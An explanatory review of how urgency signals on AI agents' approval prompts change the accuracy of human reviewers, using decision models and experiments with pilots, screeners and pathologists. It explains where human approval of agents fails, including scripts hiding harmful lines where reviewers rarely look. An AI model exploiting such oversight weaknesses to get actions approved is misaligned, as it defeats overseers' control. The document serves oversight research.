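# How urgency signals from AI systems affect the quality of human approval

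## Urgency signals, approvals and their errors

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, such as repairing software, sending email or moving money. Many agents pause before a consequential step and ask a person to allow it. The request often carries an urgency signal, which is anything on the reviewer's screen that indicates a decision must come soon, such as a severity label, a countdown, urgent wording or a high risk score. It matters whether these signals make the reviewer's decisions better, worse or merely faster, because laws and company policies rely heavily on the reviewer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that governance frameworks call for people who use high-risk AI systems to make the final decisions, but objects that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable.

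### One request, shown two ways

Suppose a web shop's payment page has stopped working and a coding agent is repairing it. The agent pauses and shows a one-line request to run the command python3 setup.py, with two buttons, Allow and Deny. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes this two-way choice as the minimal interface for approval and finds it in current products. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) uses the same command as an example of an opaque prompt. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

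Now put a red label reading "Critical" above the request, a countdown from 60 seconds beside it, and the words "Risk 82/100" underneath.

The reviewer learns from the label that a person or a rule ranked something as serious, but not what. It may be the broken payment page, which is a reason to approve quickly, or the script, which is a reason to refuse. The reviewer also cannot tell what share of red labels turn out to be right, which statisticians call the positive predictive value of an alert.

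The countdown shows that something will change in a minute, but not what will change. It also doesn't show whether the limit reflects a real circumstance, such as the shop losing orders, or a round number that a designer picked.

A risk score is a number or band that gives a model's estimate of how likely a bad outcome is. To interpret a precise-looking score such as 82, the reviewer needs to know which outcome it refers to, over what period, and whether it is a probability or only a rank among other requests. A high score for the danger of running the script would be a reason to reject the request, while a high score for the danger of leaving the shop broken would be a reason to approve it.

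A reviewer learns more from the three additions about how the system rates the situation, but nothing new about what setup.py will do, because none of them shows the script's contents.

### What "urgent" runs together

The word combines four quantities: how likely harm is, how bad it would be, how soon it would come, and what waiting costs. In the shop, suppose the script has a 2% chance of wiping out a day's orders worth $288,000, the damage would follow within a second of approval, and each minute of delay loses $200 in sales. With those figures, a reviewer could see that spending five minutes reading the script would cost $1,000, while running it unread carries an expected loss of $5,760. Reading it looks sensible if five minutes gives a fair chance of finding the fault. The reviewer can't reach that conclusion from the red label, and the countdown discourages the reading.

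The severity of an action does not determine how urgently it needs a decision. If an agent proposes to delete last year's backups, the action is severe and its consequences may surface only months later, but the reviewer can take a day to decide without causing harm. Freezing an account through which data is leaking is mild and reversible, but data keeps leaking while the reviewer decides.

"How soon" is especially ambiguous, because it can describe harm from the problem the action is meant to solve or harm from the action itself. If the problem will soon cause harm, that is a reason to hurry. Harm from the action cannot begin until the reviewer approves it, so if that harm would follow quickly, that is a reason to check first, because there will be no time to undo the action once it runs.

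OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2*, a standard format for public warnings, requires the sender to state several of these quantities separately, with mandatory fields for urgency, severity and certainty. "Expected" urgency means that people should act within the next hour, and "Likely" certainty means a probability above about 50%. Each field also accepts "Unknown", an option that a red label lacks. An optional field gives the time at which the event is expected to begin, so a sender can distinguish when to act from when the danger will arrive. The format has no dedicated field for the harm that waiting would cause. This omission matters more for approvals than for flood warnings, because a reviewer who waits may be using the time to find out whether the action is safe.

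Scales built for AI agents can be even narrower. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about the company's coding agent, describes a scale from 0 to 10 on which a model graded the harm in past sessions. A 0 means a fully reversible action confined to the local workspace, a 7 means damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and a 10 means irreversible harm across a whole company. Anthropic used the scale for analysis after the event. If a reviewer saw a 7 on an approval screen, they would learn how bad the outcome could be, but not how likely it was or how long the decision could wait.

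Time pressure is a real shortage of time to decide, whereas an urgency signal only indicates that time is short. The *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discuss models in which time pressure depends on the time available and the time the task requires. They cite earlier work by Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello for the point that a time limit need not produce pressure. For example, a 60-second countdown creates no pressure if the request takes ten seconds to check, while a reviewer with forty requests waiting and a meeting in five minutes is under severe pressure even without a countdown. An experiment that halves the time for review therefore tests something different from one that turns a label red, and a result from one may not hold for the other.

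### Consent, veto and the meaning of a countdown

The meaning of a countdown depends on what the machine does when time runs out. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed what engineers now call levels of automation. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) gives a ten-level version based on Sheridan's work. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the machine acts on its own, regardless of the supervisor. Most approval screens fall in the middle. At level 5 the machine carries out its suggestion only if the supervisor approves, which aviation researchers call management by consent. At level 6 the supervisor has a limited time to veto the action before the machine goes ahead. This is one form of what the same researchers call management by exception, in which automation may start actions without first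 getting approval.

If the 60 seconds in the shop example run out while the reviewer is on the phone, the result depends on whether the script needs consent or is subject to veto. Under consent, silence counts as refusal, so the script does not run and the payment page stays broken for longer. The countdown can only show when the request expires or when waiting is expected to become expensive. Under veto, silence counts as approval, so the script runs, and a harmful action can go through without anyone responding. Here the countdown is all the time the reviewer has. It looks the same in both cases, so a reviewer who does not know which arrangement applies may rush unnecessarily under consent or take too long under veto.

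A supervisor with a veto also has to decide when to step in. Gathering evidence for longer makes the judgement more accurate, but the situation may meanwhile grow harder to rescue. Dekker and Woods had working air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers resolve simulated incidents under proposed rules that would let aircraft manage their own routes. Stepping in early was hard to justify, and stepping in late meant taking over in the middle of a deteriorating situation. Those participants were watching a process unfold rather than answering a single request with a fixed deadline, so the finding fits best where an agent keeps working while a person looks on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes both patterns in OpenAI's Operator. The agent asks for consent before actions with real-world consequences, and on sensitive sites such as email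 it has a "watch mode" that requires active supervision, which is closer to a veto.

*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that they strongly preferred automation that asks for their consent before acting, and most often gave control as the reason. High time pressure, high workload and low task importance shifted their preferences towards letting the automation act first. Pilots may behave differently in flight, but these stated preferences suggest that people are more willing to give up the right of consent when they are busiest.

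People may also consent to an action without inspecting it. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* reports a study in which 30 pilots flew eight descent scenarios where an air traffic clearance, or the way the automation carried it out, contained a conflict. The pilots could refuse the automation's proposed action, but they often failed to do so because they missed the conflict, especially under time pressure.

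### Two errors, and what an approval rate hides

A reviewer can err by approving a request that should be refused (wrongful approval) or by refusing one that should be approved (wrongful rejection). The catch rate is the share of bad requests that the reviewer refuses. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports an experiment with 80 people and 960 approval decisions. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests, a catch rate of 45%. They approved 91.7% of legitimate requests, so they wrongly rejected about 8%. Both figures are necessary because a reviewer who refused everything would have a perfect catch rate but would stop all useful work.

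Those errors depend on two properties of the reviewer. Discrimination is how well the reviewer tells good requests from bad ones, whatever the overall approval rate. The decision threshold is how much evidence of harm the reviewer needs before refusing. With a lower threshold, the reviewer catches more bad requests but also rejects more good ones, and a higher threshold has the opposite effect. Only better discrimination can reduce both errors at once. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses signal detection theory, a formal model of such judgements, to make the same distinction for people who receive recommendations from an AI system. It compares how often people follow correct advice with how often they follow incorrect advice, and separates their ability to tell the two apart from their general inclination to follow advice.

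In the experiment on forbidden workflows, half of the requests were unsafe. The share is usually far smaller in real streams of requests, which makes the approval rate nearly useless as a measure of approval quality. For example, if 20 of 1,000 requests are harmful and two reviewers each refuse 30, both have an approval rate of 97%, even if one refused all 20 harmful requests and the other refused none of them.

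| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 970 (97%) | 970 (97%) |
| Harmful requests refused | 15 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Catch rate | 75% | 5% |
| Wrongful approvals | 5 | 19 |
| Wrongful rejections | 15 | 29 |
| Correct decisions | 980 | 952 |

A manager who saw only the approval rate could not tell A from B. But A stops three-quarters of the harmful requests, while B does little better than someone refusing 30 requests at random, who would catch 0.6 harmful ones on average. Overall accuracy is little more useful, because Reviewer A makes 980 correct decisions, the same number as someone who approved all 1,000 requests without reading them.

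The same arithmetic applies to any claim that an urgency signal "raises approvals". Suppose a red label raises reviewer A's approvals from 970 to 985, a rate of 98.5%. The rate is the same whether the 15 extra approvals are all good requests that A used to refuse, in which case the label helped, or the 15 harmful requests that A used to catch, in which case A now catches none.

Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. In a separate experiment, the company had a vendor swap one prompt per session for a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. People protecting their own files may refuse such commands at a different rate, because the testers worked in an artificial environment, and Anthropic published the result in support of replacing manual prompts with an automatic check. Nobody could have estimated the testers'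 refusal rate from the 97% approval rate, because an ordinary log of approvals does not record which requests were harmful. To measure how well reviewers catch harmful requests, an organisation needs seeded cases, which are requests with a known right answer placed among real ones. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in this way, but warn that it is also a form of workplace surveillance.

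*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the policy grants it. In Sheridan's terms, a system classified as level 5 is then operating at a higher level. The paper recommends that evaluators check how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and how good the reviews are in a sample.

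Such a reviewer may be showing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A high approval rate does not prove this, since most requests deserve approval. The bias can also lead to refusals. A reviewer who refuses every request marked "Risk 82/100" without looking at the script is making the same mistake as one who approves every request marked "Risk 5/100" without looking.

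### How urgency could lower the quality of approval

There are three plausible routes, and they can operate together.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000) cites a review of research which found that people deciding under time pressure use less information, use it more shallowly and stick to one strategy. An urgency signal might have a similar effect on a reviewer even when there is plenty of time.

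The reviewer may read just as closely but change how much evidence of harm they require before refusing. They will require more if they take "Critical" to describe the outage, and less if they take it to describe the script.

The reviewer may instead get used to the signals if they are frequent and few are actionable, meaning that they call for an intervention within a stated time. This habituation underlies alarm fatigue in hospitals, where staff respond to alarms more slowly or not at all after many that need no action. It also underlies approval fatigue among users of AI agents, who check less and less before approving after many similar requests.

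## What models of decision-making predict

Two models help predict how an urgency signal would affect each kind of error. Signal detection theory deals with thresholds, and the drift-diffusion model with evidence gathered over time.

### Where a reviewer should draw the line

Signal detection theory assumes that a reviewer forms an overall impression of how suspicious a request is. Harmful requests usually look more suspicious than benign ones, but the two groups overlap, since a malicious script can look tidy and an honest one can look alarming. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes uncertainty about what one is looking at from uncertainty about the value of the outcome. An approver faces both kinds. The paper argues that researchers tend to study one and neglect the other, although real decisions involve both.

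The strength of an impression can be expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier it is to come from a harmful request than from a benign one. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, the reviewer should refuse when the ratio exceeds

β = [P(benign) / P(harmful)] × [cost of wrongful rejection / cost of wrongful approval]

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to people who check an AI system's work. Its version also counts the value of correct decisions, which the simpler formula sets to zero. The paper describes over-reliance on AI as a threshold that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict.

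Suppose that 2% of requests are harmful and that a wrongful approval is 100 times as bad as a wrongful rejection. Then β = (0.98/0.02) × (1/100) = 0.49. Because β is below 1, the reviewer should refuse even when the evidence is evenly balanced. Refusal is the better choice whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1 in 101, or about 1%, and the average request has a 2% chance of being harmful.

The number of errors depends on discrimination, measured as d′ ("d-prime"), which is the distance in standard deviations between the average harmful and the average benign impression. *Beyond AI advice* assumes that impressions vary equally within each group, which allows d′ to be calculated from two observed rates. For an approver, d′ is the z-score of the catch rate minus the z-score of the wrongful rejection rate, where a z-score is the point on a standard bell curve that has the given share below it.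 In the experiment on forbidden workflows, the catch rate was 45% and the wrongful rejection rate was 8%, so d′ was about 1.3.

Those two rates also imply that participants used a threshold (β) of about 2.6. Half of their requests were unsafe, so this threshold would suit someone who thought a wrongful rejection was 2.6 times as bad as a wrongful approval. It would also suit someone who thought the two errors were equally bad but expected only 28% of requests to be unsafe. We can't tell from the error rates alone whether participants thought wrongful rejections were worse or expected fewer unsafe requests.

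With a d′ of 1.5 and a β of 0.49, the reviewer wrongly approves 11% of harmful requests and wrongly rejects 39% of benign ones. If a "Critical" label convinces the reviewer that refusing has become three times as expensive, because the payment page is losing orders, β triples to 1.47. If the reviewer instead takes the label as a warning about the script and believes harm is three times as likely, β falls to 0.16.

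| What the reviewer believes | β | Wrongful approvals | Wrongful rejections | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No urgency | 0.49 | 11% | 39% | 60% |
| Refusing costs three times as much | 1.47 | 31% | 16% | 83% |
| Harm is three times as likely | 0.16 | 2% | 69% | 31% |

The same label can therefore raise approvals to 83% or lower them to 31%. Discrimination is 1.5 in every row, so the reviewer is just as careful as before.

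The extra approvals are a mistake only if the urgency is false. If refusing really does cause three times the usual loss, a reviewer who kept the old threshold would incur an average loss of 1.37 per request, counting an ordinary wrongful rejection as 1. Moving the threshold reduces that to 1.08, so the reviewer is right to approve more, even though nearly three times as many harmful requests get through. If the urgency is false, the same move raises the actual average loss from 0.60 to 0.78, or by about 28%. In that case the reviewer has reasoned correctly from a false premise, which training in how to inspect scripts would not correct.

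### Evidence that takes time to gather

The drift-diffusion model describes how a reviewer forms the impression that signal detection theory takes as given. Noisy evidence arrives bit by bit and moves a running total until it reaches one of two bounds, here "approve" and "reject", at which point the reviewer decides. The total's average speed, called the drift, is high when the evidence is clear. *Sequential sampling models in computational psychiatry* (2013) describes the resulting trade-off, in which closer bounds make decisions faster but give noise more influence over them. If the total starts near "approve", the reviewer needs little evidence to approve.

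Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, give compact formulas for the error rate and the mean decision time. Let the noise be 1, the drift v, the distance between the bounds A, and the distance from the starting point to "approve" z. For a harmful request the evidence drifts towards "reject", and the chance that noise carries the total to "approve" first is

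P(wrongful approval) = (e^(−2vz) − e^(−2vA)) / (1 − e^(−2vA))

Replacing z with A − z gives the chance of wrongly rejecting a benign request, because noise must then move the total by A − z in the other direction.

The baseline is an unhurried reviewer with v = 1, A = 3 and z = 1, who leans towards approval from the start. A hurried reviewer might move both bounds in to a third of the distance, start closer to "approve", or read less attentively, which halves the drift. The approval rates below again assume that 2% of requests are harmful, and the times are in the model's units.

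| Reviewer | Wrongful approvals | Wrongful rejections | d′ | Approval rate | Mean time on a benign request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried (A = 3, z = 1) | 13% | 1.6% | 3.3 | 97% | 0.95 |
| Bounds drawn in (A = 1, z = 1/3) | 44% | 15% | 1.2 | 84% | 0.19 |
| Start moved towards "approve" (A = 3, z = 0.5) | 37% | 0.4% | 3.0 | 98% | 0.49 |
| Less attentive reading (v = 0.5, A = 3, z = 1) | 33% | 9% | 1.8 | 90% | 1.46 |

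The reviewer who narrows the decision bounds spends less time on each request and makes more errors of both kinds. Moving the starting point towards "approve" trades one error for the other, much as moving the threshold does in signal detection theory. Wrongful approvals nearly triple, wrongful rejections almost vanish, and d′ barely changes. This contrast is the models' most useful contribution to interpreting the evidence on urgency. If a label raises wrongful approvals and lowers wrongful rejections, it has probably changed what the reviewer believes or wants. If both errors rise, the reviewer has probably examined the requests less well.

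Narrowing the decision bounds lowers the approval rate from 97% to 84%, even though more than three times as many harmful requests get through. The rate falls because most requests are benign and the reviewer now refuses many of them by mistake. A manager worried about rubber-stamping might interpret the drop as vigilance. Review speed is also ambiguous, because moving the starting point roughly halves the time spent on a benign request but barely affects the reviewer's ability to tell harmful requests from benign ones.

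The contrast is clear only when one thing changes at a time. Suppose the reviewer in the first example had less time, so that d′ fell from 1.5 to 0.8, but knew it and kept to the correct β of 0.49. Wrongful approvals would stay at about 10%, while wrongful rejections would rise from 39% to 69%. A careful person who cannot examine a risky request refuses it, so the error rates look like those of a moved threshold, but calculating d′ from both rates reveals the drop in sensitivity.

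Researchers developed the drift-diffusion model largely on quick perceptual judgements, such as whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. The model fits script review less well, because a single line that deletes a database can decide the matter, and a reviewer who stops before that line has learned almost nothing about it. The predicted direction of an effect should therefore carry over better than the predicted percentages.

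### Bounds that close in as time passes

The standard model keeps the bounds fixed during a decision. Some researchers think that people demand less evidence the longer they deliberate, so the bounds collapse inward. Carland, Thura and Cisek (2019), in *The urge to decide and act*, derive this from the goal of earning as much reward as possible per unit of time. More deliberation makes a correct choice more likely, but by less and less, and it keeps delaying everything else the person could be doing. Each decision therefore has a best moment to stop, which comes at a lower level of certainty when the decision is hard. A person can follow this strategy by acting at once if confident, and otherwise continuing to look while gradually lowering the confidence required.

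The brain could follow this rule without moving any bounds. Carland and colleagues propose that during deliberation it adds a growing "urgency signal" to the evidence until the sum reaches a fixed threshold. This signal is brain activity rather than a message on the reviewer's screen, so "internal urgency" is a safer name. Recordings from monkeys offer some support. *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making* describes work by Hanks and colleagues on neurons whose activity rose during a decision regardless of the evidence. Under speed pressure, this activity started higher and rose faster.

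A reviewer with forty requests waiting has good reason to lower the standard in this way, because the five minutes spent on one opaque script could clear a dozen simple requests. But the requests that take longest are the ones whose effects are hardest to see, and an attacker can make a script hard to read. A falling standard would then be most lenient on the requests where a mistaken approval would do the most damage, unless the reviewer treats opacity itself as evidence of harm.

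Researchers dispute whether people do this. In *Of monkeys and men* (2015), Boehm, Hawkins and colleagues point out that most studies invoking reward maximisation never manipulated the rewards, and that a moving standard may gain people little over a well-chosen fixed one. Hawkins and others had fitted both kinds of model to many existing data sets, from humans and other primates, in *Revisiting the evidence for collapsing boundaries and urgency signals in perceptual decision-making* (2015). Boehm and colleagues report that the better model depended on the experiment, and that moving standards were more likely after long practice at a task or when the experimenters delayed the reward for a correct answer.

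Carland and colleagues reply that most of these experiments could not have settled the question. If the evidence stays constant throughout a trial, models with fixed bounds and models with growing urgency predict nearly the same behaviour. Their predictions differ more when the evidence changes during the trial. In a 2009 experiment by Cisek and colleagues, tokens jumped one at a time from a central pool to the left or right, and participants had to decide which side would end up with more. *On the neural implementation of the speed-accuracy trade-off* reports that a model with growing urgency could account for the results and that models with fixed bounds and long memory could not. A bias in the early tokens did not affect how long people took to decide, though Boehm and colleagues cite a later study that found early evidence did have an influence. Both camps have reviewed their own work.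 Cisek helped develop the urgency model, and three of the sceptical review's authors also worked on the sceptical survey.

The case for a falling standard is stronger when there is a deadline. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* cites work by Thura and colleagues in which people committed to choices with less confidence as a deadline approached, and work by Murphy and colleagues in which collapsing bounds fitted such decisions well. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* models drivers deciding whether to turn left before an oncoming car arrives, and its bounds close as the car gets nearer. Those drivers face a physical time limit, but a reviewer may respond the same way to a countdown even if nothing happens when it ends.

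A person also has to know roughly when the deadline is. Frazier and Yu argued in 2008 that someone unsure of it should lower their standard sooner. Miletić and van Maanen tested this idea in *Caution in decision-making under time pressure is mediated by timing ability*. In their first experiment, 47 students had 1.5 seconds to judge which of two circles flashed more often. A correct answer earned a point, a wrong one lost a point, and a missed deadline lost three, so guessing was better than not answering. Students who had reproduced a 1.5-second interval more consistently in a separate task made slower and more accurate decisions. Miletić and van Maanen also found evidence that students lowered their standard as time passed (collapsing bounds), but the amount they lowered it was unrelated to timing ability, contrary to Frazier and Yu's prediction.

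If the general idea holds for approvals, an accurate countdown could do less harm than the word "urgent" alone, because the reviewer can see how much time is left and use it. But reviewers' incentives differ from those of these students, for whom missing the deadline was the worst outcome. If silence counts as refusal, a reviewer who misses the deadline at worst rejects a request wrongly.

### Why most alerts about rare events are false

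A reviewer also has to decide how much to trust a label. Suppose an automatic check marks 90% of harmful requests as "Critical" and only 5% of benign ones. If 20 of 1,000 requests are harmful, it marks 18 harmful requests and 49 benign ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a marked request is harmful is 18 out of 67, or 27%. If only 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, the chance falls below 2% for the same check, because benign requests outnumber harmful ones by much more. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, note that the positive predictive value of warnings (the share that are correct) is often low even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds.

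An alert that is usually wrong can still deserve attention, because whether to act on it depends on the consequences of each kind of error as well as on how often the alert is right. Under the earlier assumptions about those consequences, refusing is the better choice whenever the chance of harm exceeds about 1%, so a 27% chance is ample reason to refuse or at least to read the script.

The same discount applies to labels that warn about delay. Suppose "Critical" means that refusing does three times as much harm, but the label is correct only a quarter of the time. A reviewer who knows this should treat refusal as 1.5 times as harmful on average, which raises β from 0.49 to 0.74, rather than to the 1.47 that an always-correct label would justify. Wrongful approvals would then rise from 11% to 17%, rather than to 31%. A sensible reviewer who has seen enough false labels should respond only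 slightly to later labels.

People discount alarms less neatly than the models predict. Researchers call alarm fatigue caused by repeated false alarms the cry-wolf effect, and Breznitz's 1984 work on the psychology of false alarms is an early and much-cited treatment of it. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) describes an experiment in which alarms interrupted 138 students during a demanding task. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, which is called probability matching, and about 10% answered all the alarms or none.

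Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms wastes information, though it feels like a fair compromise. If 75% of alarms are true and nothing distinguishes the true ones, a person who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time. A person who answers a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Similarly, an approver who knows that 2% of requests are harmful but cannot tell which, and refuses 2% to match that rate, will catch only 2% of the harmful ones on average.

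Averages can make matching look more common than it is. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) had students run a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm flagged faulty containers. In every condition, the alarm caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied the share of true alarms from 10% to 90% by changing only how many containers were faulty. In the first experiment, the 56 participants could not check alarms. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, average response rates looked almost like perfect matching, but few individuals behaved like the average. Of the 35 people in those groups, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 answered some, and 3 answered nearly all.

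The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared in the second experiment, in which 80 participants could check an alarm against reliable data. Checking took about eight seconds away from another paid task. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, most people checked nearly every one, and nobody ignored nearly all of them. Raising the checking time to about 14 seconds in a third experiment changed little. The effect returned in the fourth experiment, when the researchers increased the workload by adding another task. Of the 12 people with the least reliable alarm, 3 ignored more than 90% of its alarms.

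For approvals, this suggests that habituation depends heavily on whether the reviewer can inspect the contents of a request. A reviewer who sees only "python3 setup.py" and a red label is like the first group, who could judge the label only by its record. A button that opens the script makes the reviewer more like the second group, if the queue leaves enough time to use it. However, reading a script is less reliable than the check in these experiments, which always gave the right answer.

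### Predictions to test

The models make several predictions about urgency signals:

- A label that reviewers take to describe the cost of delay should raise wrongful approvals and lower wrongful rejections. If they take the same label to describe the danger of the action, the errors should move the other way. In both cases d′ should stay roughly constant.
- A real cut in the time for review should lower d′. Both errors should rise unless reviewers compensate by refusing whatever they could not check. The same result from a countdown that leaves ample time would mean that the signal alone had shortened or weakened the examination.
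- If reviewers lower their standard as a deadline approaches, late decisions should be less accurate than early ones on equally difficult requests. The comparison must hold difficulty constant, because hard requests take longer and produce more errors even with fixed bounds. Information that appears late should also carry more weight.
- Labels should lose influence as reviewers learn how often they are wrong. The loss should be greatest where reviewers cannot check a label or are too busy to do so.
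- Reviewers who believe a false label should respond to it as they would to a true one, so the harm it does will show only when someone compares their decisions with the real costs.

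## Experiments that cut the time for review

Several experiments bear on the prediction that actually cutting review time makes people worse at telling what they should approve from what they should reject. In most of them, a machine gives advice on a task such as screening luggage or comparing faces, and a person makes the final decision.

### Consent in the cockpit

An experiment with airline pilots most closely resembles using an approval screen, because the automation needed their consent. The 30 Boeing 757 pilots in *Management by consent in human-machine systems* missed more of the conflicts built into their descents when time was short. They were particularly bad at noticing that the automation was carrying out a clearance inappropriately, especially when it did more than they expected.

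Olson explains why extra actions are hard to notice. Pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to check that what they expected has happened rather than scan all the instruments. In some aircraft, entering a new landing runway also deletes every altitude restriction for the descent, and pilots often overlook the deletion because they have no reason to look for it. Someone reviewing setup.py could make the same mistake by looking for the lines that repair the payment page and missing one that copies customer records elsewhere. When time is short, reviewers will probably skip the checks that nothing prompts them to make before they skip others.

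People can also miss an error when the information that reveals it is on screen. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page that revealed an error still missed it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

Time was only one influence on the pilots' performance. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) also examined the type of conflict and whether the display used text or graphics. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) adds that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation both contributed to missed conflicts. Too much trust in the automation therefore cannot fully explain the misses. Some pilots may have let a bad action through because they trusted the controllers who had requested it.

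### Less time to look

*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) measured both kinds of error. The 45 participants, all novices, searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives, and half of the images contained one. One group had 10 seconds per image and the other had 5. Participants uncovered each image piece by piece with a mouse, so the researchers could record how much of it each person inspected. In half of the trials, an automated aid that was 85% accurate marked the bag as safe or dangerous before the participant looked.

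Accuracy was 90.4% with 10 seconds and 83.7% with 5. The shorter limit raised the rate of missed weapons by 9.4 percentage points and the rate of false alarms by 4.0. If clearing a bag corresponds to approving a request, both wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections increased. Discrimination fell from 2.81 to 1.96 on a measure similar to d′, as the models predict for a real cut in time. But participants' decision threshold shifted so that they needed more evidence before reporting a weapon, instead of compensating by stopping the bags they had failed to search properly.

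The rules of the task may have encouraged this. The researchers had told participants that a bag would count as clear if they did not answer in time. One person in the 5-second group always let the time run out instead of clearing a safe bag. The task therefore resembled a veto, in which silence counts as approval. Under a consent rule, unanswered requests would count as refusals, so with the same time limit, more of the errors would probably be wrongful rejections.

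Mouse records show that hurried participants inspected a smaller area before clearing a bag that held no weapon, although they searched faster (13.8% of the screen per second, against about 9.3%). They also relied more on where weapons usually appeared. One quarter of the image held 70% of the weapons, and the 5-second group was 4.8 points more accurate there than elsewhere, while the 10-second group was equally accurate everywhere. Searching the most likely place first is sensible when time is short, but it offers little protection against an attacker who hides harmful code where reviewers rarely look.

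Rieger and colleagues found no sign that hurried participants depended more on the aid. They had little reason to rely on it, because people working alone were right 88.3% of the time and the aid only 85%. With the aid, their accuracy fell to 86.3%.

The outcome can also depend on when people see the advice. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) used a similar luggage task with time limits of 4.5 and 9 seconds. Participants worked either alone, with a highly reliable aid or with a less reliable one. When the advice came before the inspection, the shorter limit harmed performance with or without an aid. When it came afterwards, only those working alone did worse under the shorter limit. Apparently, participants who had already inspected the luggage could use the advice to make up for the lost time. Even so, people working with an aid mostly performed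 worse than the aid would have on its own.

### Whether hurried people follow the machine more

Checking whether people change their answers after seeing advice measures reliance more directly. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, had 129 people judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave a first answer, saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system, then gave a final answer with no time limit. The researchers had truthfully told them that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

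| Viewing time | Final accuracy | Answers changed | Fall in accuracy when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 77.6% | 17.7% | 44.4% |
| 5 seconds | 79.3% | 17.0% | 45.3% |
| 10 seconds | 79.8% | 14.8% | 31.1% |

The last column shows the share of their initial accuracy that participants lost after seeing a wrong answer from the system. They lost more when they had less viewing time, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each participant saw only two wrong answers per time condition, so the experiment cannot rule out a meaningful increase in accepted errors.

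The rise in changed answers was significant, but it overstates how much reliance grew. First answers were right about 63% of the time after 2 seconds and 68% after 10, so hurried participants disagreed more often with a mostly accurate system. By a rough calculation from the published averages, these extra disagreements account for about half of the extra changes. An earlier version of the experiment, with photographs that proved easier to match, showed the same overall pattern but no significant effects.

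Participants switched to the system's answer more often when they were less confident in their own. When they had only guessed, they switched in 30% of trials where the system was right and 33% where it was wrong. When they had felt certain, they switched in 6.7% of trials either way. They seem to have followed their own doubts more than the quality of the advice, which they could not check because the photographs were no longer visible.

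For estimates on a scale, researchers can measure how far people move as well as whether they move. The usual measure is the weight of advice, which is the person's change of estimate divided by the original gap between their estimate and the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first estimates 30%, sees advice of 50% and settles on 40%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely.

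Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, applied a version of this measure to 28 pathology staff, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images had a 10-second countdown, after which the screen restricted further interaction.

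Average reliance on the AI system rose significantly, from 0.48 without the time limit to 0.54 with it. These figures come from a modified formula that ignores whether people moved toward the advice or away from it. If someone moves from 30% to 20% when the advice is 50%, the original formula gives −0.5, but the modified one gives 0.25. Random differences between estimates made two weeks apart can therefore look like reliance, and hurry may make those differences larger. However, a regression that accounted for direction also showed more reliance with the time limit. The weight on the AI system's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight on the person's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

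The extra reliance did not lead participants to abandon more correct judgements. Rosbach and colleagues counted a judgement as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one kind of DNA test requires that share of tumour cells. Both with and without the time limit, participants dropped a correct judgement for a wrong one that matched the AI system's in 19 of 280 cases, or about 7%. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as more severe automation bias, but with only 19 widely scattered cases in each condition, the gap could easily be due to chance.

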